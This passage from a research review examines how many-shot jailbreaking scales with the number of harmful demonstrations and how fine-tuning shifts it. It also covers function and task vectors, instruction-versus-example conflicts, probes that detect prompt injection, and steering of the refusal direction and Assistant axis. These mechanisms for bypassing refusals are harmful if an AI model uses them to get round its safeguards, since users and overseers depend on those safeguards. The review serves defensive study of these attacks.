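The subject of the demonstrations mattered in Anil and colleagues' tests. Demonstrations about discrimination alone did not make Claude 2.0 answer harmful questions about deception, whereas demonstrations on a range of other subjects did. The evidence view predicts this. Compliance on one subject is evidence of an assistant with one lapse, and compliance on many subjects is evidence of an assistant without limits. (Broad misalignment from narrow bad advice, which later studies found in some models, is harder to square with this result.)

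Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, so they picked up the harmful behaviour from fewer demonstrations. It is less clear whether this holds for in-context learning in general. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion weights, a formula with the same exponent for every size fitted the results on tests of truthfulness and school maths, but not on the psychopathy questions.

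Changing the two speakers' labels in the prompt moved the intercept but barely changed the slope. This makes sense if safety training depends partly on the usual chat format, while learning from demonstrations does not.

### What fine-tuning changed

Anil and colleagues next tracked the curve through the two usual stages of post-training, imitation of example dialogues and reinforcement learning. Both stages raised the intercept, so harmful replies became less likely after any given number of demonstrations. Neither reduced the exponent. (One caption in the paper has the intercept falling, but the text says that it rose.)

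Reinforcement learning can also make a model more confident in its most likely replies, which by itself would lower the probability of an unusual one. Tests that varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much the model favours likely tokens, showed that this effect accounted for only a small part of the rise.

They then trained models specifically to resist the attack. The training prompts contained up to ten demonstrations, with every combination of harmless and harmful questions and answers, and the target reply was always harmless. In tests with up to 30 demonstrations, the intercept rose again and the exponent stayed about the same. They got the same result from reinforcement learning on many-shot prompts, using a smaller model from the same family.

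In the supervised version, the curve for harmless replies did become flat. Harmless demonstrations had made such replies more likely, but after enough training they made no difference because the model gave harmless replies anyway. Fine-tuning can therefore remove the influence of demonstrations on a behaviour it teaches directly, but it did not remove their influence on harmful replies.

The test has two main limits. It used up to 30 demonstrations, only three times as many as the longest training prompt and far fewer than the 256 that worked against Claude 2.0, so it cannot show what training on prompts with hundreds of demonstrations would do. It also measured the probability of particular harmful replies, not how often the trained models gave harmful answers.

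Raising the intercept may be enough in practice, as Anil and colleagues acknowledge, because every model has a maximum prompt length. But the increase can be very large. If α is 0.5 and a prompt has room for 1,000 demonstrations, a reply's score has to stay above 4.6 with all 1,000 to keep its probability below 1%. C then has to be at least 4.6 × √1,000, or about 146, compared with 8 in the earlier example.

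The small models that Arora and colleagues trained showed a similar pattern, although their tasks did not involve refusals. Demonstrations could bring back tasks whose prior probabilities fine-tuning had lowered, and larger models needed more fine-tuning to suppress those tasks.

### A power law or a sigmoid

In the belief model of Bigelow and colleagues, without steering, the probability instead follows an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

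P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + γn^(1−α))))

With K = 0, the power law gives P = e^(−C·n^(−α)). Over a moderate range of n, it can be almost impossible to tell apart from the sigmoid. The table compares the power law from the earlier example with a sigmoid that has α = 0.5, b = −3.17 and γ = 0.328, chosen so that the curves meet at 16 and 64 demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Power law | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
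| 1 | 0.03% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| 16 | 14% | 14% |
| 64 | 37% | 37% |
| 256 | 61% | 89% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 99.9% |

Between 16 and 64 demonstrations, the sigmoid and power-law curves stay within about three percentage points of each other, but they separate at both ends. With no demonstrations, the sigmoid still gives a positive probability, here 4%, while the power law gives zero. With very many demonstrations, the sigmoid approaches 100% much faster.

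Researchers could therefore distinguish them by measuring log probabilities after zero, one and two demonstrations, and again after many hundreds. Short answers would work best because they avoid the problem of alternative wordings.

Existing results point in different directions at the two ends. For few demonstrations, Anil and colleagues found that a "bounded" power law sometimes fitted better:

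score = C·(1 + n/n₀)^(−α) + K

This function stays nearly flat until n approaches the constant n₀ and then falls like an ordinary power law, so it has a finite value at zero, as the sigmoid does. They note that it may fit well only because it has one more adjustable parameter. They also found that with many demonstrations, the curves for all five models became straight lines on logarithmic axes, whereas a sigmoid would keep bending downwards.

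Bigelow and colleagues reproduced the jailbreak study's curves for harmful personas on Llama 3.1 8B. The close fit of their sigmoid does little to settle the question, because the difference between 99% and 99.9%, where the formulas disagree most, barely affects a correlation between probabilities.

Arora and colleagues' comparison of four formulas does not settle the question either. On seven real models, the formulas' average errors were all between 16.0% and 16.8% of the average probability, and a sigmoid in the logarithm of n did slightly better than the others.

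### Results on later models

The effect persists in newer models, although most detailed measurements come from small open ones. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the report published with the model, includes a many-shot test from the original research. In that test, the model acted on requests for harmful advice about 25% of the time, almost exactly the same rate as two earlier models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic adds that its protections against the most dangerous uses do not depend on the model's refusals.

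More general tests suggest that models have since become harder to misuse. *JailMeter* (2026) tried eleven jailbreak methods on twelve Llama and GPT models and found that the methods usually succeeded less often on newer models. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 cooperates with misuse less than any other model the company tested. These results combine many kinds of misuse, so they do not show whether developers have reduced the exponent for many-shot prompts or only raised the intercept.

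### Whether length alone is enough

Each added demonstration also makes the prompt longer. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that length matters more than content. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful or ordinary questions and answers, continuous prose, or meaningless text. They then asked several Llama and Qwen models 50 harmful questions, after removing any that models answered without such a prompt.

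Harmful material was not always the most effective. In the Llama models, ordinary questions and answers led to more harmful replies than harmful material did at every length. At a given length, the number of question-and-answer pairs made little difference. If this held generally, many-shot jailbreaks would have little to do with learning from harmful examples.

But these prompts also began with an instruction to misbehave. When Kim and colleagues used a safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the prompts were close to their maximum length. With the harmful instruction, attack success peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell, then rose again near the maximum. Success may have fallen because the harmful instruction lost influence as the prompt grew. If so, the fall is little evidence about refusals.

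The final rise may also occur because models get worse at many tasks, including refusing, as prompts approach their maximum length. Arora and colleagues discarded results from the last tenth of each model's maximum prompt length because many models perform worse there.

The founding study compared equal numbers of narrow and varied demonstrations, and only the varied ones worked on a new subject. Length alone cannot explain this difference, at least for Claude 2.0.

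Kim and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B before post-training. Harmful demonstrations made harmful replies more common, but ordinary ones did not. After post-training, the model was less affected by harmful demonstrations but more affected by ordinary ones. Perhaps post-training had made the model less likely to follow harmful text, while a long series of answered questions still showed an assistant that answers everything. That would fit the evidence view but would not explain why meaningless prose had an effect.

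### One mechanism or two

Several results favour a common mechanism. The three behaviours in the founding study depend on different parts of a model's training, but demonstrations displaced all three along the same kind of curve. The belief model fits harmful personas and merely unusual ones equally well. Arora and colleagues' small models show that fine-tuning and demonstrations can interact in this way even when no values are involved.

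Trained values clearly matter, but that doesn't show that safety refusals give way through a separate mechanism. When the examples in its context contradicted the request, Claude Opus 4.6 followed requests for agreeable or true sentences far more often than requests for disagreeable or false ones. A strong prior would have the same effect. There would be evidence of a separate mechanism only if trained values also changed how quickly a model learns from demonstrations, and neither ordinary nor targeted safety training noticeably changed that speed.

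Researchers have also found a "refusal direction" in models' activations. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that removing it at one layer at least doubled vulnerability in ten of twelve models. Bigelow and colleagues treat adding or removing a direction as a change to the prior, so the refusal direction could be where the model stores its tendency to refuse, rather than a separate mechanism.

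Two findings are harder to explain with a low prior alone. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that as harmful demonstrations accumulated, a model's activations for the same harmful request moved towards those for harmless requests. The model may therefore have stopped recognising the request as harmful, rather than recognising it and expecting to comply. In the second finding, a short warning nearly cancelled the effect of 205 demonstrations on Claude 2.0, which would be surprising if the model only counted examples.

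For now, it seems most reasonable to treat refusal as a behaviour with a very strong prior, and to allow that recognising harm may be a separate step that demonstrations can also disrupt. A more direct test would be to train one model both to refuse harmful requests and to follow an arbitrary harmless habit, such as never using a certain word, until the two were equally firm without demonstrations. If contrary demonstrations then weakened them at different rates, refusal would be more than a habit with a strong prior.

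## Whether instructions and examples form the same internal task representation

Suppose a user tells a model to name each country's capital, but the examples in the prompt pair countries with currencies. The model's response to "Egypt" shows which task it performed, but not how it resolved the conflict. The instruction and the examples may both shape a single representation of the task, so that the instruction's influence shrinks as the examples push that representation towards currencies. Or each may form its own representation, in which case both could be present at full strength and a later step would have to select one.

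Goal neglect requires separate representations of the instructed task and the task shown in the examples, or something close to it, because the model has to keep representing the instructed task while it does something else. The evidence view fits more naturally with a single running estimate of what the conversation calls for. Cohen and his co-authors gave each task its own unit in their Stroop network, but nobody designs the task representations in a language model, so researchers have to look for them.

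The question also matters because a head that attends to both the instruction and the examples has to divide its attention between them, so each new example can reduce the instruction's share. If separate heads attend to the two, forty examples need not weaken the instruction's signal.

### Capturing a task as a vector

For *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) gave models a few pairs such as "France → Paris", followed by another country and an arrow. They copied one middle layer's activations at the final arrow and called them a task vector. The country before that arrow was different from the one they tested later, so the vector could not contain the test answer. They then gave the model only "Egypt →" and replaced the activations at the arrow with the task vector. If the model answers "Cairo", the vector must have supplied the task of naming the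 capital.

Over 18 tasks and seven models, using a vector instead of examples kept around 80% to 90% of the accuracy the models had with examples. With neither examples nor a vector, the figure was 10% to 20%. When Hendel and colleagues converted the country-capital vector directly into words, the top ten included "Paris", "capital", "cities" and "administrative".

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task to particular attention heads. For capitals, their procedure works like this:

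1. Give the model many prompts with country-capital pairs and a new country, and keep those it answers correctly. Record each head's output at the last token and average it over the prompts.
2. Shuffle the capitals, so that France might go with Tokyo. The examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run a shuffled prompt again, but replace one head's output with its average from the first step. Score the head by how much this helps:

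   score = P(correct capital | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(correct capital | shuffled prompt)

4. Average each head's scores over many prompts and tasks, and select the heads with the highest averages. The sum of their average outputs on country-capital prompts is the function vector for that task.

If, in an invented example, replacing one head's output raised the probability of "Cairo" from 5% to 12%, that head would score 0.07. Todd and colleagues used the ten highest-scoring of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights.

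They added the vector to the activations at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. Given only a country's name, GPT-J then produced the right capital 83% of the time, counting only countries whose capitals it got right when given examples. The vector also worked in ordinary prose. GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands" with tulips, windmills and cheese, but with the vector it continued with Amsterdam.

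The country-capital vector encodes more than a list of likely answers. The words closest to it are capitals, such as Moscow and Bangkok, but when Todd and colleagues built a substitute vector to match its top 100 words, the substitute worked only 58% of the time. For four of the other five tasks, such substitutes worked less than 6% of the time. Adding a function vector in the late layers had little effect, so the vector seems to trigger computation in the layers that follow.

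Those later layers can fail to use the task signal. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) studied abstract patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a function vector raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 1% to 86%. When the researchers also switched off nine attention heads that read the signal in later layers, accuracy fell to 13%. So a model can contain a strong task signal without acting on it, as goal neglect requires. In this experiment, however, the researchers caused the failure.

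### Different heads for instructions and examples

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended the method to instructions. For each of 50 datasets, they showed a much larger model some examples and had it write candidate instructions, such as "Map country names to their capitals" for the country-capital dataset. They then kept the five instructions per dataset that worked best with the model under test.

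They also needed an equivalent of the shuffled examples, text that looks like an instruction but gives no information about the task. They used sequences of tokens about as probable as the real instruction, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. The choice among these made little difference to which heads scored highest, so they averaged the results.

In the best models, adding an instruction vector raised accuracy on prompts without examples or instructions from below 20% to above 50%. But the instruction vectors came mostly from different attention heads than the example-based vectors. Of the top 20 heads for each type of prompt, only 7 were shared in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and only 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones.

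The overlap is small but well above chance. The 8-billion-weight model has 1,024 attention heads, so two random sets of 20 would share 0.4 heads on average. Davidson and colleagues conclude that models use different but partly overlapping mechanisms for instructions and examples.

Comparing only the top 20 heads for instructions with the top 20 for examples may exaggerate how separately models process the two. The top heads for examples had much higher scores than those for instructions, which suggests that models spread the processing of an instruction over more heads. Some heads outside both lists could process both instructions and examples.

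If the two vectors carry different information, adding both should help more than adding one. It did in every main model except the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where the chosen layer seems to have been a poor one. But adding two vectors also changes the activations more. When Davidson and colleagues added the *same* vector twice, some models did about as well as with one of each. Part of the benefit therefore comes from the larger change, but the researchers did not determine how much.

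They also built mixed vectors by choosing attention heads with one type of prompt and recording those heads' outputs with the other. These always worked less well than vectors that used the same type of prompt for both steps, but the drop was usually smaller when the heads were chosen with instructions and their outputs recorded with examples than in the reverse case. Vectors from unrelated heads did no better than adding no vector. So the heads that matter for instructions also play a minor part in learning from examples, while the main heads for examples are less useful for instructions.

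Instruction vectors also worked poorly when the researchers added them to prompts with ten shuffled examples. Those examples demonstrate no competing task, but their presence seems to make an instruction's signal less effective. This effect may matter more to the conflict between instructions and examples than the number of heads they share.

### What post-training adds

Vectors from examples worked well in models that had only been pretrained, but vectors from instructions generally did not. Davidson and colleagues compared four versions of OLMo 2 7B from successive stages of training. Instruction vectors became more effective after the model learned to imitate example replies, and again after it trained on pairs of better and worse replies. The final stage, reinforcement learning, added little. Camassa and Shiller found much the same pattern in a later OLMo model's resistance to contrary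 answers.

Post-training could teach a model to form a task signal from an instruction, to act on such a signal, or both. Davidson and colleagues took instruction vectors from post-trained models and added them to the pretrained versions. In three pretrained models, this raised accuracy almost to the level of their post-trained versions. These pretrained models could evidently already act on the signal but lacked a reliable way to produce it from an instruction. The Llama 3.2 models gained nothing or did slightly worse, so this may not hold in general.

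Post-training did not change the number of shared heads. Davidson and colleagues suggest that it adds another way of inferring the task without changing the original one, which is used for examples. If so, examples have an older and more concentrated route to the output, which may help explain why they often displace instructions. This explanation is a guess, because the tests did not involve examples displacing instructions.

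### Evidence for a shared representation

Other experiments suggest that a model represents a task similarly whether it is given instructions or examples. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, tested three models that accept both text and images. They specified six tasks, again including country-capital, with text examples, image examples or an instruction. The task vectors clustered by task, whether they came from text or images.

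A task vector from text examples also worked on images. The model Idefics2 was shown text pairs of countries and capitals, then an image representing a new country, and it named the capital 11% of the time. Injecting the task vector from those pairs, instead of showing the pairs themselves, raised this to 61%. Vectors from instructions also transferred to images, and averaging them with vectors from examples improved results when there were few examples.

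This need not contradict the results on attention heads. Luo and colleagues used Hendel's kind of task vector, which is the model's whole state at one token, whereas a function vector includes only the output of selected heads. One set of heads could read the instruction and another the examples, and both could still write similar information to that token. Davidson and colleagues found some sign of this. The two prompt types shared only a few heads, but the outputs of those heads were more alike in later layers.

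Instructions and examples might form the same task representation through separate mechanisms. In that case, examples would not stop the model from processing the instruction, but the two signals would have to compete or blend in the shared representation.

The Idefics2 result also resembles neglect. The text pairs contained enough information to produce a usable vector, yet the model mostly failed to apply it when given the image. Luo and colleagues note that the model often described or repeated its input instead. The neglected task came from examples, so this kind of failure is not limited to instructions.

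### Copying without a task

An induction head could continue a series of "EU" answers by copying, without representing any task, but it could copy "Cairo" only if "Cairo" was already in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues had proposed that induction heads drive much of in-context learning, so it matters whether function vectors are a separate mechanism.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. To identify induction heads, they gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and looked for heads that attended, at each repeated token, to whatever had followed that token the first time. They identified function-vector heads by Todd's method. The top 2% of heads on each measure did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped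 by 5% to 15% in the other five.

Yin and Steinhardt then disabled induction heads and function-vector heads by replacing their outputs with an average. At first, removing either type reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples. But heads that scored high on one measure usually scored fairly high on the other, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test, this time sparing heads of each type that also ranked at the top for the other. In models with over a billion weights, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced it a lot, and the difference between the two grew with model size.

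Much of the disagreement with earlier work comes from measuring in-context learning differently. Olsson's group measured how much prediction improves over a long text. In most of the models, induction heads had more effect on that measure, and function-vector heads had more effect on task accuracy.

Many function-vector heads also began as induction heads during training, but no function-vector heads became induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning to copy helps a model later learn to represent tasks. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this idea by training two models from scratch, each with a billion weights. They trained one normally. For the other, they used a method they call HAPAX, which ignores the model's error on any token that completes a pair of tokens already seen in the same text. This removed 31.7% of the training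 signal and most of the reward for copying.

The HAPAX model was 66% less accurate than the normal model at repeating random sequences, but it still learned tasks from examples. On tasks whose answers do not have to appear in the prompt, it did better than the normal model in 13 of the 22 cases with a statistically significant difference. When the researchers excluded examples that contained the right answer, it did better in 26 of 28. In an earlier version of the paper, *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) report that the HAPAX model named 42% of capitals correctly, compared with 30% for the normal model.

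Function-vector heads still developed and mattered, so strong copying does not seem to be needed first. But the method reduced copying without eliminating it, and a model trained with a stricter version, which removed 52.5% of the training signal, did worse than the normal model on most tasks in the standard test.

These results suggest that examples can displace an instruction through at least two processes. A model can answer "EU" by copying alone, but to translate new questions into French, it must represent a rival task. Camassa and Shiller found that most models resisted varied answers for longer than they resisted fixed ones, which fits this distinction. One could test the distinction by post-training a HAPAX model to follow instructions. If the distinction is right, the model should resist "EU" answers unusually well but gain much less resistance to French translations.

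Attention heads that carry an effect are not always specific to it. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studied how labels in the examples can override the meaning of the words to be classified. In Pythia-1B, replacing the outputs of four heads with those from a control prompt undid 87.6% of the effect. Switching off the main heads did not undo it, and also made the model worse on the control prompt. These heads seem to promote labels in general, whether correct or incorrect.

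### When the task is represented

People are thought to hold a task set ready between one stimulus and the next. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, looked for something similar in Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. Their prompts alternated questions marked "Q:" with answers marked "A:". At each marker, they tested whether a probe could identify the task and whether the activations would make a model do the task when moved into a prompt without examples.

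Once the prompt contained one complete example, a probe could identify the task almost perfectly at every marker. It also did well on a subset of tasks that shared the same words, so it was not simply recognising each task's vocabulary. But activations could transfer the task almost only at the colon after "A", just before the answer. At the other markers they had almost no effect on most tasks, and they became effective again at the next answer.

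The transferable signal improved with more examples on 12 of 14 simple tasks, which fits the evidence view. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) also fits this view, finding that a function vector from several examples is close to the sum of each example's contribution and that the model attends more to informative examples. The model accumulates evidence in the sense that each new answer draws on more examples, although the usable signal appears and disappears.

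The vector can also capture only part of what a prompt calls for. When a prompt called for several different small tasks in a row, the vector from the colon triggered only the first. The signals for the later tasks formed partly at the commas between the answers.

This fits poorly with the inertia view, because an old task cannot stay continuously active in these models if its active form disappears between answers. The old task could still interfere if the model rebuilt it from the old examples each time. That would resemble what Waszak, Hommel and Allport found in people, where a word brought back the task it had once accompanied, more than it would resemble a task set that slowly fades. The persistent signal that the probe detects is a better candidate for a state held over time, but it did little to make a model do the task.

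Li and colleagues moved activations from only one token and one layer at a time, so they could have missed a task representation spread over several tokens or layers. That probably happened with two counting tasks. The models learned these tasks from examples, but even after 32 examples the moved activations recovered less than half of the models' accuracy.

### Conflicts and limits

In the experiments by Davidson and colleagues, instructions and examples always called for the same task. None of the studies here extracted both vectors from a single prompt whose instruction and examples conflicted. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) examines examples that contradict one another rather than examples that contradict an instruction.

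A few experiments come close. Hendel and colleagues gave LLaMA-family and other models examples of one task and injected the vector for another:

| Task in the examples | Injected task | Correct on the examples' task, no injection | Correct on the injected task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the next letter | Capitalise the letter | 92% | 77% |
| Give the last item in a list | Give the first item | 95% | 78% |
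| Put a verb in the past tense | Put it in the "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

The later layers could still attend to the examples, but the injected vector mostly determined their output. This result does not show how two signals compete, because the injected vector overwrote the one the examples had produced.

Todd and colleagues added the function vector for antonyms, without erasing anything, while GPT-J processed a sentence that called for a synonym. The share of antonyms in its answers rose from 2% to 53%. Luo and colleagues showed the reverse, using an injected instruction vector to override a task set by the prompt. Either examples or instructions can therefore determine the task if researchers intervene strongly enough, but these results don't show what happens when both signals arise naturally.

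Researchers could learn more from the capital-and-currency prompt by measuring the instruction's signal for "capital" and the examples' signal for "currency" as the number of examples grows. If the "capital" signal held steady while the answers switched to currencies, that would suggest the model forms two representations and chooses between them later. If the "capital" signal shrank as currency answers became more common, the examples would probably be displacing the instruction's representation itself.

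Even that result might not extend far beyond simple tasks. Davidson and colleagues mostly used models with 3 or 8 billion weights and tasks with very short answers. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) found that function and task vectors worked well for antonyms and for picking out a word like "not". But the vectors restored at most about half of a model's accuracy at finding which part of a sentence the "not" applies to.

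Function vectors also work badly for numerical tasks. In *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that existing methods failed on small transformers trained to infer mathematical functions from examples. A weighted sum of attention head outputs, with learned weights, did better. Rød and colleagues observed context stickiness in transformers of this type, so a function vector in its original form may be the wrong tool for finding what persists in them.

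## What internal signals predict about which side wins

If a probe found a steady signal for "capital" inside a model that was answering with currencies, that signal alone would not explain the answers. The word "capital" is in the prompt on every trial, so the probe might detect it equally well whether or not the model obeys the instruction.

A signal is readable if a probe can recover it from the activations. It is predictive if measuring it before the model answers lets us forecast the answer better than we could from the visible features of the prompt. It is causal if changing it changes the answer. Many signals are readable without being predictive or causal.

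What a probe can show also depends on what researchers train it to read. If they train it to read an instruction's content, it can show that a displaced instruction is still represented inside the model. A probe for the outcome can't show this, because it detects only that the model has settled on an answer.

### Reading both sides of a conflict

Jiao, Wang and Hu, in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, put a single wrong example among correct ones. In one task, models had to infer an arithmetic operation from the examples. In the other, they had to learn invented names, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat". Without the examples, models could only guess, so their answers could not come from training alone.

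Across four small models, one wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58. Accuracy still fell when seven of eight examples were correct. On the arithmetic task, when the wrong example caused Qwen3-4B to change a correct answer to an incorrect one, the new answer used the wrong example's operation 81% of the time.

Simply adding up the evidence would not produce this result. In the earlier "EU" calculation, each example multiplied the odds by nine. With those invented figures, seven correct examples and one wrong one would favor the correct rule by 9⁶, or about 531,000 to 1.

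The same error also did more damage at some positions than at others, which a count alone cannot explain. Jiao and colleagues trace this difference to attention heads that attend more to particular positions. Those positions need not be the most recent, so the difference does not necessarily support inertia.

When the prompt contained one wrong example, the confidence of probes trained to recognise each operation was well above its usual level for the wrong operation. Both operations were easiest to detect in the early and middle layers.

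To see when the model chose between the correct and wrong operations, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into words as if that layer were the last. They changed the task slightly so that the model had to name the operation. Both operations had little probability until the late layers. When every example was correct, the correct operation then reached 53%. With one wrong example, it reached 39% and the wrong operation reached 22%.

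The models represented both rules early and selected one late. But these figures describe typical behaviour, so they do not show whether an error is more likely on a particular prompt when the model represents the wrong rule more strongly.

Prompt injection raises the same problem. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, an early version of which had the title "Are you still on track?", tried to detect injected commands from a model's activations. They recorded the activations at the last token after the model had read only the user's task, and again after it had also read a retrieved document. The difference between the two is the activation delta:

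delta = activations after task and document − activations after task alone

A simple probe trained on these deltas separated clean documents from documents with an injected command almost perfectly. In all six models, it scored a randomly chosen document with a command higher than a randomly chosen clean one at least 99% of the time. The test included jailbreaks and malicious instructions, which were not in the probe's training data.

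A second detector measured how far the document had moved the model from its original task. This distance was about the same whether or not the model carried out the injected command, so it could be used to detect the command but not to predict whether the model would follow it. This may be an advantage for a security tool, since failed attacks are worth catching too.

The distance was somewhat related to behaviour. When the user asked Mixtral 8x7B to summarise a conversation and told it more and more firmly to ignore any instructions in it, the distance fell from 1.15 to 0.54, about the same as for clean documents. Abdelnabi and colleagues are unsure what the activations capture. They suspect the signal may reflect structural features, such as a change from data to instructions, because it is already present in early layers.

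*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) gives more reason for caution, because it found that probes can pass the standard test by tracking how far a conversation has progressed and how much text the agent has just read. Adding clean runs of the same tasks and harmless look-alikes to the training data removed most of this shortcut in applications the probe had seen. In new applications, detection depended on the model and the threshold. *DriftNet* (2026) describes another method, BASIS, which is closer to a forecast because it separates inputs that a model would resist from those that would succeed.

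### Forecasting the answer

The strongest forecast of which side wins comes from Balp-Straffon and colleagues, who tested eight models on 41 pairs of conflicting instructions. They found that putting an instruction in the system role makes some models more likely to follow it and others less likely. Llama 3.1 8B obeyed the system message least often, in 10% of conflicts, though it followed the same instructions over 94% of the time when nothing opposed them.

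The researchers trained probes to predict which side Llama would follow, using its activations at the last token before the reply. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. The best probe was right 97% of the time.

Much of that accuracy does not require looking inside the model. A classifier given only which conflict it was, how each instruction was worded and which one came from the system was right 80% of the time. Adding the activations raised accuracy by 17 points, so they held further information about the outcome before Llama wrote its first word.

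The best figures for two other models are weaker evidence because they come from tokens in the reply itself. The 95% for Qwen2.5 7B comes from the last token, and the 93% for gpt-oss-20b comes from the first. By the end of a reply, a probe could simply detect that the reply is in Spanish.

The probes also failed on unfamiliar kinds of conflict. When the researchers trained them on one category of instruction and tested them on another, average accuracy was 50% for Qwen and 56% for gpt-oss. A general signal that the system message was losing should have carried over between categories.

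Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe the instruction hierarchy as an internal process that can be readable even when it loses. However, their probes detect which side won, which a probe could do even if the model no longer represented the system's instruction at all.

Internal signals from an earlier turn can also predict which side wins. *The Assistant Axis*, by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, compared three models' average activations when they answered as themselves with their average activations when they played other characters. The position of a model's activations along the line between these two averages measures how closely the model resembles its usual Assistant character at that moment.

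One experiment used 2,750 opening exchanges, each giving a model one of 275 roles and one of ten unrelated questions. Each exchange was followed by 440 harmful questions, one at a time. The model's position on the scale in its first reply correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it then gave harmful answers.

The measurement comes before the harmful question, so it can forecast the model's response, but only roughly. Even a correlation of 0.52 accounts for only 27% of the variation. Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but playing a demon led to more harmful answers than playing an angel. The roles came from instructions, so the result does not show that the scale can forecast the effect of demonstrations.

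In longer conversations, the content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next position on the scale, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. This is evidence against inertia, although earlier turns could still affect the model's position indirectly by shaping what the user wrote.

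### Changing the answer

Jiao and colleagues looked for the attention heads behind their models' errors and found two kinds. Vulnerability heads are mostly in the early and middle layers. They attend heavily to the example at a certain position, and their output changes a lot when that example is wrong. The researchers scored each head at each position by multiplying the two:

vulnerability = attention to the example × change in output when the example is wrong

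When a wrong example appears, support for the correct rule over the wrong one falls more in some attention heads than in others. These susceptible heads are mostly in the late layers.

The researchers then masked five, eight or ten heads at a time, removing their contribution, and measured accuracy on prompts with a wrong example. The table gives the largest relative gain from masking each kind of head and the range of results from masking random heads.

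| Model | Vulnerability heads | Susceptible heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +8.5% | +10.3% | −0.9% to −4.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.9% | +1.9% | −0.4% to −4.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +11.1% | +4.3% | −0.7% to −4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.6% | +2.0% | −0.9% to −4.9% |

The gains of over 10% that the paper emphasises are relative, so a model at 50% accuracy would rise to about 55%. They also occurred in only two of the 24 combinations of model, kind of head and number of heads. The heads contribute to the errors but do not seem to cause most of them.

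Masking vulnerability heads also reduced the later susceptible heads' support for the wrong rule, which suggests that the two kinds of head work in sequence. In Qwen3-4B, the two tasks shared ten of their top 20 susceptible heads and four of their top 20 vulnerability heads. The late mechanism that chooses between rules may therefore be more general than the early one that processes the examples.

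Steering had a larger effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a probe on each of four conflicts and averaged the four directions. Adding this average to the model's activations raised its obedience to the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%, counting only coherent replies.

The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised obedience to only 15.6%, and it also caused refusals and repetition. Another direction, from a probe trained on all the conflicts together, appeared to produce 27.6% obedience at one setting, but 98.3% of the replies were repetitive loops. A direction can therefore predict the outcome well and still be nearly useless for changing it. The researchers' three methods for finding directions all gave accurate probes, but these pointed in very different directions, and two of the three pairs were almost at right angles.

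The steering results also provide better evidence about whether the model retains the losing instruction. The researchers tested each conflict in both directions. In one, the system message asked for a reply beginning with "Hello" and the user asked for one beginning with "Greetings", or the reverse. Adding the same vector made Llama follow the system message most of the time in both versions. A vector that only promoted "Hello" could not do this, so the model must still have had access to the system's instruction.

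The same was true of a conflict between bulleted and numbered lists. But with JSON and verb tense, steering worked in only one direction. When the system message asked for plain English and the user wanted JSON, Llama followed the system message 85% of the time, but it hardly ever did so when the requests were reversed. In that conflict, the vector may just have pushed Llama towards plain English. The test covers one model and four conflicts, and the researchers had used the same four conflicts to build the vector.

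Lu and colleagues showed that the Assistant scale is causal too. They stopped a model's activations from drifting too far from the Assistant by replacing the activations h at certain layers with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the direction of the Assistant, h·v is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 2, the formula adds 3 in the direction of v. If the position is above 5, the formula changes nothing.

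This method, called activation capping, reduced harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the settings partly by how well they worked on these same jailbreaks, so the reduction on new ones could be smaller.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a similar signal for refusals in 13 open chat models. They averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted:

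refusal direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

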